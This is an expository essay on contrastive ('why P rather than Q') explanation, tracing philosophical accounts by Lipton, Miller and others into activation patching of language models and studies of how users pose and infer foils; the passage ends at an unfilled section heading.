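# Contrastive explanation of AI systems: from the questions people ask to experiments inside the model

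## What a contrastive question is and what patching does

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P happened and Q did not. Philosophers of science worked out much of the theory in the 1980s and early 1990s. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, later adopted it because people who question a decision often have a different one in mind. Mechanistic interpretability, a neighbouring field, studies what the parts of a neural network compute. Its standard experiment, activation patching, also compares two cases, so its result can answer a user's contrastive question, depending on how the experimenter chose the cases.

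*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, uses the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" Suppose the answer is "Because she was hot." This is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but it is useless to someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because the heat was just as much a reason to do that. The event and its cause are the same in both cases, and the answer is true in both.

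The *fact*, P, is the event the asker wants explained, and the *foil*, Q, is the alternative the asker has in mind. Askers often leave the foil unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could have many foils, such as Elizabeth opening the window or Michael opening the door. Taking the foil to be simply "Elizabeth did not open the door" does not help much, because that covers nearly all of these alternatives at once. Miller reports that an answer to such a general question would have to give all the causes of the fact.

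### The difference condition

Explainable AI has mostly built on the philosopher Peter Lipton's account of what an explanation must contain to fit one foil and not another. *Making a Difference* (Lipton, 1993) starts with a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official may blame the government for not keeping food reserves. They need not disagree, because the drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why the famine happened in India rather than in other countries where the rains also failed.

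Lipton's *difference condition* generalises from such cases. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, meaning the events that led to what happened instead of Q. In Lipton's example, Smith contracts paresis, a disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, it explains why he rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis does not explain the contrast, although it still caused his illness.

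David Lewis's rival account shows why the word "counterpart" is important. Lewis proposed that the explainer should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, he explained why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing the invitation from Monash. Lipton asks us to suppose that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation still passes Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it no longer explains the choice. The difference condition excludes the Monash invitation because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart. Lipton concedes that he has no principled definition of a counterpart, only that people can usually tell in practice. He also leaves open what to do when fact and foil differ in several causes at once, as they nearly always do in real life.

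Restricting the question in this way is useful in practice. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many causes that also make the car run normally, and removing one of these might just stop the engine. The owner does better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

Lipton noticed that his difference condition has the same structure as a controlled experiment. John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" compares a case where an effect occurs with a case where it does not. If the two cases share every possible cause except one, and that one is present only where the effect occurs, the investigator may infer that it is a cause. Lipton notes that the difference condition works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, as there are with Smith and Jones. When someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer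 rose rather than fell, there is only one thermometer, and its mercury rose. Elizabeth's door is a similar case because there is only one Elizabeth and one hot afternoon.

On Lipton's view, the asker would ideally compare Smith with Smith himself, had he stayed well. Nobody can observe that, so Jones serves as a stand-in. Everything the two men's histories share then becomes fixed background, including factors nobody has thought of. Choosing another healthy man would change that background. Whoever picks the comparison case therefore decides, partly without knowing it, which causes can show up as differences.

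### Two contrasts, one for outcomes and one for inputs

The word "counterfactual" is confusing here because writers use it for two things, which Miller distinguishes. A foil is another *outcome* that forms part of the question, such as the door staying closed. A counterfactual, in Miller's usage, is a case in which the *cause* is absent, such as the afternoon being cool, and it is used to investigate what caused what.

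The causes of an AI system's output that a user can most easily imagine changing are in the input, so the same distinction gives two pairs. The *outcome contrast* is the pair of outputs being compared, the fact and the foil. The *input contrast* is the pair of inputs an investigator compares to find out what makes the difference.

Some philosophers of causation have separated the two sides similarly. The ordinary view is that causation relates two events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) lists several rivals, including one on which causation relates four: "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". For example, Elizabeth's being hot rather than cool caused her to open the door rather than leave it closed. The four-place view is contested, but its form is useful for keeping track of what an experiment compares, even if one doesn't accept it as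 metaphysics.

*Causation and contrast classes*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, defends a version in which the cause and the effect each have a class of alternatives. The causal claim is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all of the alternative causes stand in the right relation to the alternative effects or none does. Suppose Elizabeth would have left the door closed on a cool day but opened it on a stifling one. Then "being hot rather than some other temperature" has no definite effect on the door, and the investigator has to say which other temperature. The same problem arises when researchers change a neural network's input, since some changes to an image or sentence will produce the foil and others will not.

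### The parts of a model that matter here

A *classifier* is a model that takes an input and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Miller describes an imaginary one that sorts pictures of arthropods, and gives a small table of each type's features. In the table a beetle has six legs and a spider has eight, so "it has six legs" is a fair answer to "Why beetle rather than spider?" If the foil is a fly, that answer no longer works, because flies also have six legs. The beetle and the fly also match on wings, stingers and compound eyes, and differ only in the number of eyes, which the table lists as two for the beetle and five for the fly.

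The example above applies the difference condition to a table of features. A neural network that sorts photographs contains no such table, and a researcher has to find out whether it counts legs at all. The network's last step gives every label a raw score, or *logit*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A language model does much the same with a far longer list of labels. Its labels are tokens (words or pieces of words), and it scores each one as the possible next token of a text.

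*Activations* are the numbers that each part of the network computes between the input and the scores. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets people without a technical background experiment on language models, describes activations for such readers. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and refines that list layer by layer, drawing on the tokens before it. The list at a given layer and token is an activation. It changes when the input changes, whereas the model's weights, the values it learned in training, stay the same.

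A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The definition intentionally depends on the method used to find the circuit. One reason for this appears in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). To test a circuit, researchers replace what the rest of the network computes, and they must state where the replacement values come from. These may be averages over many examples, optimised constants, or activations the model computed for one other input. The last option makes a comparison between inputs part of the test.

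*Activation patching*, the experiment behind much of this work, takes three runs of the model. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the original run uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model continues with "Rome". The contrast run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the third run, the researcher enters the Colosseum prompt again, replaces one activation with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the activation carried information that separates the two cases. If the output doesn't change, the information was probably elsewhere, although the network may also hold a second copy that compensates for the change. Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers and tokens. Most papers call the first two runs "clean" and "corrupted", and some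 researchers copy activations from the original run into the contrast run instead.

Patching can be more selective than setting an activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zeroing an activation disturbs the output if the activation matters for anything at all, such as the sentence being in English, its stating a location, or the landmark being the Colosseum. A well-chosen second prompt changes only one of these. As Lipton's account would lead us to expect, patching then misses components that deal only with what the two prompts share. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds the components that handle the difference between Merkel and Biden, but misses any component whose job is to make the answer a country, because both prompts call for one. This helps someone who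 asks why the model wrote "Germany" rather than "America", but would be little help to someone who expected the name of a political party.

### What the asker leaves open

A contrast can enter a patching experiment in two places, one of which is the measurement. Researchers can score the effect of a patch by the *logit difference*, the raw score for one output minus the raw score for another. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), for example, describes patching measured by the logit difference between two classes. The two outputs can be the asker's fact and foil. If the question is why the model labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", the experimenter subtracts the score for "beetle" from the score for "spider".

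The other place is the second input, which the asker usually hasn't described. The model has labelled one picture once, so the question is in the same position as the one about the thermometer, and the experimenter has to supply the missing case. It could be a photograph of a real beetle, the same spider with two legs painted out, or the same spider on the kind of leaf where beetles tend to sit. Each would fix a different background, and some might not produce the label "beetle".

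*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual advice that the second input should remove the relevant information and leave the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. This advice is sound, and it narrows the choice of input. It doesn't settle the choice, because a foil doesn't specify which information is relevant, and that is very often what the asker wanted to know.

More than one input can lead to the same foil, and the choice between them affects what patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a sentence that interpretability researchers have studied heavily: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The natural next word is "Mary", and someone might ask why the model wrote that rather than "John". To get "John" instead, a second prompt could keep the opening and have Mary give the milk. A different prompt could also swap the names in the opening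 to "Mary and John". The outcome contrast is the same for both prompts, but the recipient's name moves from second place to first in the first prompt and stays in second place in the other. Patching with the first prompt can therefore pick up components that track where the recipient's name stands as well as which name it is, while patching with the second holds the position fixed and picks up only the name.

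In practice the experimenter makes this decision, or whoever built the dataset has already made it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. MIB pairs every input with a counterfactual input in advance, so all entrants face the same comparison, which is sensible for ranking methods. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that in patching the second prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two kinds of second prompt, one that changes the symbol marking the correct option and one that changes the option's content. A user who asks why the model picked B rather than C has supplied an outcome contrast, but the experimenter needs an input contrast, and the user's question does not determine which one.

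## Whether people ask contrastive questions

A user can supply an outcome contrast only if they have a foil in mind. Explainable AI researchers who assume that users have one often rely on Miller's survey, which drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller picked out four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know. One was that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, even if they only say "Why P?"

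Miller's argument starts from psychologists' finding that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. Someone who finds an event unexpected was presumably expecting something else, which is the foil. A user who mentions the foil therefore also points to the part of the system they don't understand.

Miller also argues that contrastive questions take less effort to answer. In his arthropod example, the number of legs is enough to explain "beetle" rather than "spider", whereas a full explanation of the label "beetle" would also have to cover wings, eyes and stingers. The explainer does not need to know the other causes to answer the contrastive question.

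Much of this comes from three earlier authors. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1980 that every why-question asks why P is the case rather than the other alternatives in a "contrast class". The psychologist Denis Hilton, who treated explanation as a kind of conversation, argued in 1990 that people explain why a puzzling event happened in one case and not in a contrasting one. Lipton argued the same year that it is easier to give a difference between fact and foil than a complete explanation.

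Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that all why-questions are contrastive, which is a claim about what such questions mean. The second is that most of the questions people actually ask are contrastive, which has to be checked by counting. The third is that contrastive answers help people more, which needs experiments on users and comes up later. Miller's point about surprise supports the second claim, but only to the extent that people ask because they are surprised, and he mentions curiosity as another reason. He also reports a dissent by Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who think that curious people often ask plain questions, with no hidden foil, to see how a fact fits into the world. Even a surprised person may not have a definite foil, since a chatbot's reply can startle someone who had no particular other reply in mind.

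### Counting questions about plans

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues collected questions about automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They used Prolific, a website that finds study participants, to recruit 15 people with no background in planning. The participants received detailed descriptions of three problems and watched an animation of a plan for each. In one, a family of five had to cross a river by boat; in another, trucks and aeroplanes had to deliver six packages; and in the third, a robot had to place objects on a grid.

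Participants watched each animation again and wrote down their questions until they could think of no more, giving reasons if they had them. They could ask anything about the first animation. For the other two, the researchers told them to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan.

This produced 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions, 6 what-questions and 5 how-questions. Krarup and colleagues then sorted them by fact and foil. The table below merges their four categories for order and timing.

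| What the participant asked | Foil under the coding scheme | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Why the plan uses an action | The plan does not use it | 75 |
| Why the plan uses one action at a certain point | The plan uses another, named action | 35 |
| Why the plan leaves out an action | The plan uses it | 17 |
| Why actions come in this order or at this time | A different order or time | 24 |
| What- and how-questions, and why-questions not about the plan | None that the system could use | 17 |

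The paper reports that 89.9% of the questions were contrastive, counting the 151 of the 168 questions that fall in the first four rows of the table. This leaves out six why-questions that Krarup and colleagues also regard as contrastive but that were not about the plan. For example, one participant asked why a pink square in the animation had turned green. Including those six gives 157 questions, or 93.5%.

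Neither percentage measures how many participants had a foil in mind. The researchers split every why-question into a fact and a foil, and supplied the foil themselves when the participant left it out. If someone asked only why the plan used an action, the foil was that the plan did not use it. The researchers counted what- and how-questions as non-contrastive. Every why-question about the plan therefore counted as contrastive, so the 89.9% is the share of questions that asked why about the plan.

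The paper's significance test is also limited to question words, since it compares the numbers of why-, how- and what-questions with an even three-way split. It treats the 168 questions as independent, although 15 people wrote them.

The 35 questions that named another action, about a fifth of the total, are better evidence. One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. It seems fair to add the 17 questions about missing actions, which brings the share to 31%, because someone who asks why the plan didn't use a truck has told us what they expected. Some of the questions about order and timing probably belong here too.

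The 75 questions about why the plan used an action are harder to classify. Krarup and colleagues think users probably had their own plan in mind and asked about actions that weren't in it. This may be true of many users, but others may not have seen what the action was for. The instruction to give reasons could also have led people to mention foils they wouldn't have mentioned otherwise.

The coding scheme makes more sense from an engineering standpoint. Krarup and colleagues built a system that turns the user's foil into a constraint, solves the planning problem again with that constraint, and shows the new plan beside the old one. "Do not use this action" works as a constraint, and although such a foil is broad, the planner produces one specific plan without the action. The planner chooses that plan, though, so it may not be an alternative the user had in mind.

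People also ask different questions at different stages. Krarup and colleagues predicted that most questions would be why-questions only among users who know the problem well. They cite studies of other situations with different results. When people assessed an AI agent playing the video game StarCraft, over 70% of their questions were what-questions, largely because the game hides so much information. People learning an unfamiliar simulation tool mostly asked for definitions. In a project to automate drilling, users first asked how the planner's model worked, then asked about particular actions once they trusted it.

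### What designers hear from users

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) looked at a wider range of products by interviewing 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. (This is Sarah Miller, not the author of the survey.) The interviewees first listed questions that users ask, then went through cards of typical questions, which the researchers had written to match what existing explanation methods could answer.

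The interviews produced 170 user questions. Many were about the training data, the meaning of the output or the system's overall logic, but questions about why the system had made a particular prediction came up for every product. The designers often ranked the card for these why-questions at the top.

Several of them complained that their tools could answer "why" but not "why not". One had used LIME, an algorithm that scores how much each feature of an input contributed to a prediction. With LIME, she could see that a garment was unlikely to sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference. Designers of text systems had a similar problem with tools that highlight the keywords behind a prediction, because the keywords did not explain why the system had made a mistake.

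These complaints are good evidence that some users want contrastive answers, but weaker evidence of how many do. The researchers put "why" and "why not" on the same card to save time, so the ranking can't separate them. The designers were also speaking on behalf of their users. Liao and colleagues cite the survey's argument from surprise when they conclude that why-questions often imply a "why not", so the interviews don't give that argument much independent support.

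Question words are also an unreliable guide to whether a question is contrastive. One designer said that after an unexpected result, users most likely want to know "how did the system give me this answer?" Such a user may well have had another answer in mind, but Krarup and colleagues would have classed the question as non-contrastive because it is a how-question. Their method can therefore miss foils as well as add them.

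Few of the reported questions asked what change of input would alter the output, which is what a counterfactual explanation provides. The card for such questions also covered "what if" questions and questions about which changes would leave the output the same. The designers recalled only three user questions of these kinds and did not rank the card highly. Liao and colleagues point out that few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations, and that people might ask for them more if they knew about them. Wanting to know why the model didn't answer C may lead to wanting to know how to make it answer C, but the two are different, and the interviews suggest that users mostly ask why.

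### The dispute over whether all explanation is contrastive

Counting stated foils can't settle whether *every* why-question is contrastive, because philosophers who think so hold that the foil is there even when unstated. Shan reviews the arguments over this view, called contrastivism, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*. Its main support is the ambiguity of plain why-questions. "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" could mean why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned green rather than not burning, or why this sample burned rather than others. These questions have different answers, so contrastivists conclude that the original question has no satisfactory answer until someone supplies the contrast.

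Paul Markwick, following Paul Humphreys, replies that someone might just want to know what produced the green colour, without wondering why it wasn't red. The contrastivist can say that this person is asking why there was a green flame rather than no green flame. But a foil is supposed to narrow the question, and this one doesn't, so Victor Gijsbers calls the move ad hoc.

Michael Strevens objects to the same move on more technical grounds. In Shan's simplified version, explaining why P rather than not-P requires explaining why not-P failed to occur, while explaining P does not, so the two questions can't be the same. This version isn't very convincing, because for not-P to fail to occur is simply for P to occur. Shan replies that a contrastivist can choose a narrower foil than not-P. That brings the dispute back to Markwick's example and whether someone can ask about the green flame with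 no alternative in mind. I think it's hard to rule out that they can.

 Someone who has never seen a green flame may have no expectation for it to violate.

Non-contrastivist philosophers try to reduce questions that name a foil to ordinary why-questions. Dennis Temple and John Carroll treat "why P rather than Q?" as "why P and not Q?" Shan objects that this loses the contrast whenever P already rules out Q. For example, winning a majority of the electoral votes explains both why Donald Trump became president in 2016 and why Hillary Clinton did not. But someone who asks why Trump rather than Clinton became president wants to know why he, and not she, won those votes.

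Lipton has another argument against this kind of reduction. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If a contrastive explanation had to include an ordinary explanation of P, it would be at least as hard to give as the ordinary one. Carroll replies that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. But the preference only ranks the two plays, and Lipton could have had it and stayed at home.

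David-Hillel Ruben suggested instead that we explain why P happened and how P prevented Q. This works for elections, where only one candidate can win, but not for Lipton's paresis example, where one man's illness didn't protect the other. Ruben later allowed relations between P and Q other than prevention, which avoids the counterexample but makes the proposal less definite.

Shan considers Christopher Hitchcock's version the most promising of these. Hitchcock reads the question as "why P, given that either P or Q?" Given that Lipton was going to one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which one he chose. A contrastivist can accept this analysis and say that the "given" clause is the contrast in another form, so it is not clear which side the analysis supports.

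Hitchcock's reading also fits the way researchers score patching experiments. If *d* is the logit of the fact P minus the logit of the foil Q, the probability of P, given that the output is P or Q, is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). This probability depends only on *d*, so an experimenter who measures the logit difference is measuring how strongly the model favours P, given P or Q. This is true whichever side is right about explanation in general.

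Gijsbers argued in 2018 that the two sides have little left to disagree about. In his view, a full explanation of P would include everything that made a difference to whether P happened, and a contrastive explanation is the part that covers what made the difference between P and Q. This accounts for Lipton's theatre example, because a part is easier to give than the whole. It also allows for Markwick's plain question, although a complete answer would be too long for anyone to give. Whether to reserve the word "explanation" for the part or the whole is then only a matter of terminology.

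Shan doubts that the distinction is worth keeping when drawn this way, because if nobody can give a full explanation, there are no actual examples of the non-contrastive kind. Gijsbers could accept that there are none and treat the full explanation as an ideal. His account is still useful to anyone building an explanation tool. It implies that any answer to a plain "Why P?" will leave out most of the causes, and that the choice of which to keep will suit some foils better than others, whether or not the user had a foil in mind.

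Shan also objects that real explanations often contrast causes as well as effects, as in the four-place claim about Elizabeth and the heat. Shan misreads Gijsbers as saying that people usually want such explanations. Gijsbers thinks everyday questions rarely take this form, because the asker doesn't yet know which causes to ask about. Someone who knew enough to ask about the heat could simply ask whether Elizabeth was hot. Similarly, a user who wants to know why a model picked B rather than C would need to know what mattered in the input before choosing a second input to compare it with.

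## Working out which foil the asker has in mind

A journalist reportedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "that's where the money is." The journalist presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Miller's *Contrastive explanation* (2021) traces the use of this story to the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who argued in 1981 that we always explain a state of affairs relative to a set of alternatives. An explanation tool can also answer the wrong question if its designers assume one foil and the user has another in mind.

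### Types of contrast

Van Bouwel and Weber, who defended plain questions with no hidden foil, also sorted contrastive questions by what they compare. Some compare two properties of the same object, as in "Why did the model label this picture 'spider' rather than 'beetle'?" Others compare two objects, as in "Why did the model label this picture 'spider' but that one 'beetle'?", or two times, as in "Why is the label 'spider' today when it was 'beetle' last week?"

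Hilton's work adds contrasts with a norm, where the asker wants to know why something departed from the usual course of events. Miller gives an example from Germund Hesslow. When a barn burns down, people accept a dropped cigarette as the explanation, although the fire also needed oxygen and dry hay. Hesslow argues that people are comparing the barn with normal barns. For a cause to explain the difference, he requires that this barn would not have burned without it and that it would have had the same effect in the other barns. A dropped cigarette would have set them on fire too, but oxygen fails the second condition because they all contain it and are still standing. Similarly, a user may ask why a model got one picture wrong when it usually gets such pictures right.

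Knowing the type of contrast isn't enough to identify the foil. Sutton and the journalist were both contrasting two things Sutton might do, so they agreed on the type but still misunderstood each other. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) points out that these classifications don't explain how a listener works out which contrast the asker intended.

### Foils that never happened and foils that did

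The type of contrast affects what the explainer has to find. Miller, building on work by the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. A *counterfactual question* asks why P happened rather than Q, where Q is hypothetical and could not have happened together with P. A *bi-factual question* asks why P happened in one case and Q in another, where both cases are real. Contrasts between two properties of one thing usually lead to counterfactual questions, while contrasts between objects or times lead to bi-factual ones.

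Miller defines the answers using a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables with equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. For the imaginary arthropod classifier, the variables are the number of legs, eyes and wings, whether there is a stinger, whether the eyes are compound, and the label. The answer to a counterfactual question is a pair of settings, X = x and X = y, for one or more of these variables. It must meet the following conditions:

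- X = x is at least part of a cause of the fact in the actual case.
- The foil is false in the actual case, but X = y would be at least part of a cause of it in some hypothetical case that the model allows.
- The two settings have no values in common, which is Lipton's difference condition.
- X leaves out no variable that could be added while still meeting the other conditions.

If the question is why the classifier chose "bee" rather than "fly", the answer is that the picture shows a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have no stinger and two wings. The six legs are part of the cause of "bee", but the answer omits them because flies also have six. Miller proves that changing all the listed features to the foil's values would produce the foil. In this example, a bee with no stinger and two wings matches the table's entry for a fly.

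For a bi-factual question, X = y must instead be part of a cause of the foil in the second real case. If someone shows the classifier a bee and a fly and asks why the labels differ, the answer is again the stinger and the wings. The counterfactual and bi-factual answers agree here because the table gives only one description of a fly. Photographs of flies vary a great deal, and Miller's definition for counterfactual questions requires only *some* hypothetical case, so the explainer has to choose one. A bi-factual question supplies the second case, so it fixes both the inputs and the outcomes being compared. Patching compares two runs, so it has the bi-factual form even when the user asked the counterfactual question.

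Bi-factual questions also cover some situations that "rather than" questions describe badly. A user might ask why a model's answer changed after an update, where the difference may lie in the model and not the input, or why two quite different inputs got the *same* output. Miller said in 2021 that he knew of no work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions, although he thought there was demand for it. He cites a study of clinicians using a diagnostic system in intensive care, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily similar diagnoses. He reads this as a request for a bi-factual explanation, which goes slightly beyond what the clinicians said, since they might also have wanted to see similar patients with the same diagnosis.

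Under Miller's definition, an explanation, unlike a cause, must also tell the asker something new. Suppose the classifier returns "unknown" for a spider with seven legs, and the asker already knows that the animal has eight eyes and no stinger. The useful answer to "Why 'unknown' rather than 'spider'?" is that the animal has seven legs rather than eight. The explainer therefore needs to know both the foil and what the asker already believes.

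*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) argues that Miller's definition inherits problems from the older definition of explanation it builds on, and proposes two variants that use later definitions of explanation. The distinction between hypothetical and real foils does not depend on these formal details.

### Comparing Alice with Bob

In *Can You Tell the Difference?*, Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) formalize questions about two real cases, of the form "Why is *a* an instance of C, but *b* is not?" They work with databases that combine general rules with facts about individuals (the ABox), so that a program can draw logical conclusions from the two together.

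In their example, candidates get a job interview if they are qualified and have published in a journal. Candidates are qualified if they lead a research group or have funding, and postdocs cannot lead groups. Alice has a journal paper, leads a group and has funding. Bob is a postdoc whose one paper appeared at a venue that isn't listed as a journal. The database implies that Alice gets an interview but not that Bob does.

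A contrastive answer to why Alice got an interview and Bob didn't compares them on the same route to qualifying. Alice's paper is in a journal and Bob's is not, and only Alice has funding. If the two halves of the question are answered separately, the answers could be that Alice got an interview because she has a journal paper and leads a group, and that Bob would have got one if his paper had been in a journal and he had funding. Both are correct, but they don't fit together well because the first treats Alice as qualified through her group and the second would qualify Bob through funding.

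Koopmann and colleagues write the reason for Alice's interview as a pattern with blanks, such as "x published at y, y is a journal, x has funding from z". They fill in the blanks once for Alice and once for Bob, inventing a funder for him. They call the parts that are true of both candidates the *commonality* and the parts true only of Alice the *difference*. This partly answers Lipton's question of what counts as a counterpart. Bob's paper is the counterpart of Alice's because it fills the same blank.

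More than one pattern may fit, though. In another explanation, Bob would have needed a journal paper and to be the leader of Alice's group. This explanation keeps more in common between the candidates, but it contradicts the fact that Bob is a postdoc. Koopmann and colleagues therefore define several standards, including the smallest difference, the fewest contradictions and the largest commonality. The funding explanation has the fewest contradictions, the group explanation has the largest commonality, and both have a minimal difference. So even when the asker names both people, the best explanation depends on which standard is used.

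Their prototype looks for explanations with a minimal difference. On two collections of existing databases, the differences averaged 1.4 and 1.3 facts. The researchers generated the questions at random and tested no users, so the results show that the answers can be short but not that people would find them helpful. The method also needs explicit rules and facts, which a neural network does not provide.

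### How people infer an unstated foil

Besch and Gerstenberg studied how a listener works out the foil when the asker says only "Why P?" They recruited 200 people through Prolific and gave each person 15 short vignettes, three variations on each of five scenarios. In one vignette, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works better than opening the window, and the air is hotter outside than inside. Sally then opens the window, and someone asks why. The possible foils are that Frank opens it, that Sally leaves it closed, and that Sally turns on the air conditioning.

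The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 50. One group chose which of three options the asker of a why-question had in mind as the foil. The other groups judged the same options in other ways, without seeing the question. For each of the 45 options (three per vignette), the researchers compared the percentage of people who chose it as the foil with the percentage who chose it in each of the other groups.

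| Question put to the group | Correlation with foil choices | Variation in foil choices explained |
|---|---|---|
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 | 67% |
| What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 | 37% |
| What could happen next? | 0.58 | 33% |

The people who said what could happen next did not know what Sally would do. Besch and Gerstenberg call these people's answers *prior expectation* and judgements of what could have happened instead *hindsight expectation*. Prior expectation, hindsight expectation and closeness together explained 72% of the variation, only slightly more than hindsight expectation alone. In a separate analysis of individual choices, hindsight expectation and closeness predicted the foils better than treating the three options as equally likely, but prior expectation did worse than that baseline.

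The difference between hindsight and prior expectation makes sense in Sally's case. Before she acts, we expect Frank to do something, because he is the one who wants cooler air. Once we hear that Sally opened the window, we may infer that she was hot too, or wanted to do Frank a favour. The more natural question is then why she didn't use the air conditioning. The explainer should therefore consider the outcome when guessing the foil, not just what most people would have predicted beforehand.

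I would be cautious about how much better hindsight is. The group that judged hindsight was asked what could have happened "instead", and all three readings of Sally's question in the foil group used the same word. The two tasks may be so similar that a high correlation is unsurprising. The hindsight question was also about what was possible, which is not quite the same as what anyone expected.

The experiment also had no real asker, so it measures which foil listeners attribute to an asker, and they may agree on the wrong one. Besch and Gerstenberg told participants to assume the asker knew as much about the scenario as they did. This is rarely true of someone questioning an AI system, who may not know what information the system used.

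The vignettes were also all about people's actions, and participants chose from three ready-made foils. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that future studies let people come up with their own foils. They note that written questions lack the stress of speech, which can show what the contrast is. If the journalist had stressed the word "banks", Sutton's answer would have been reasonable. They also raise the possibility that explainers prefer foils they have a good answer for, which would be a problem for automated tools too.

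### Language models on the same task

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, sampling 50 one-letter answers for each vignette and question. They checked how often each model's most common foil was also the most common human choice. Llama-3.1-70B matched in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. Random guessing would match in about 5 vignettes.

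The two better models did less well at matching the full spread of human answers. The researchers measured this with cross-entropy, which shows how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, so lower is better. Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75, whereas using half of the human participants to predict the other half gave 0.86. Both models did worse than giving each of the three options an equal chance, which would score ln 3, or about 1.10. This is probably because their repeated answers were concentrated on one option even where people disagreed, which cross-entropy penalises heavily.

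The human figure of 0.86 also shows how much people disagreed. We would get about the same figure if two-thirds of people chose one foil and the rest split evenly between the other two. With that split, a system that always predicted the most popular foil would still disagree with a third of people.

The models' foil choices were also only weakly related to their own judgements of what could have happened instead, which explained 37% of the variation in choices for GPT-5.2 and 31% for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for people. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models follow likely sequences of words that happen to overlap with human judgements. The experiment can't establish this because it measured only the models' answers, not how they produced them. The models also had to answer with a single letter, and they might do better if they could reason first.

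### Asking, predicting or covering several foils

The most direct solution is to let the user name the foil. MYCIN, an early expert system, let users ask "Why didn't you do X?" Koopman and Renooij, in *Persuasive Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks*, also start from a user who asks why the outcome was *t* instead of *t′*. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may need to state their foils too. This takes some effort, and some users have no definite alternative in mind. Others may name something the system can't produce. If someone asks the arthropod classifier "Why not 'ant'?" and it has no label for ants, then on Miller's account the answer should be that it has no such label, because there is no difference between fact and foil to report.

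Predicting the foil saves the user this effort. Buçinca and colleagues have built explanations around predicted foils, and Winikoff has proposed a rule for implicit ones. But a wrong prediction may go unnoticed if the explanation doesn't mention its foil. For example, a user who wanted to know why an animal was classified as a beetle rather than a fly could take "because it has six legs" as a complete answer. "It is a beetle rather than a spider because it has six legs" lets them see that the answer is to a different question.

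A surprised user is usually asking about the label they expected, which may not be the model's runner-up, the label with the second-highest score. Suppose the model labels a picture "spider", with "beetle" second, and the user is sure that it shows a bee. The user's foil is "bee", however low its score. The worse the model has misread the picture, the lower the correct label may rank. Using the runner-up as the foil is a shortcut that works if the user wants to know what nearly happened. In a language model, though, the second-ranked token may just be another way to begin the same answer.

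The explainer can also answer for every plausible foil at once, which is easier when one answer covers several of them. In Miller's table, only the bee has a stinger, so "it has a stinger" explains "bee" rather than any of the other three labels. No single feature does this for the fly. The number of eyes distinguishes it from a beetle but not a bee, and the number of wings distinguishes it from a bee but not a beetle. A system could therefore ask for the foil only when the answer depends on it, as it does for the fly but not for the bee. With thousands of possible labels, though, the system would first need a shortlist of plausible foils, which means predicting what the user might have expected.

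## Finding a changed input that produces the foil

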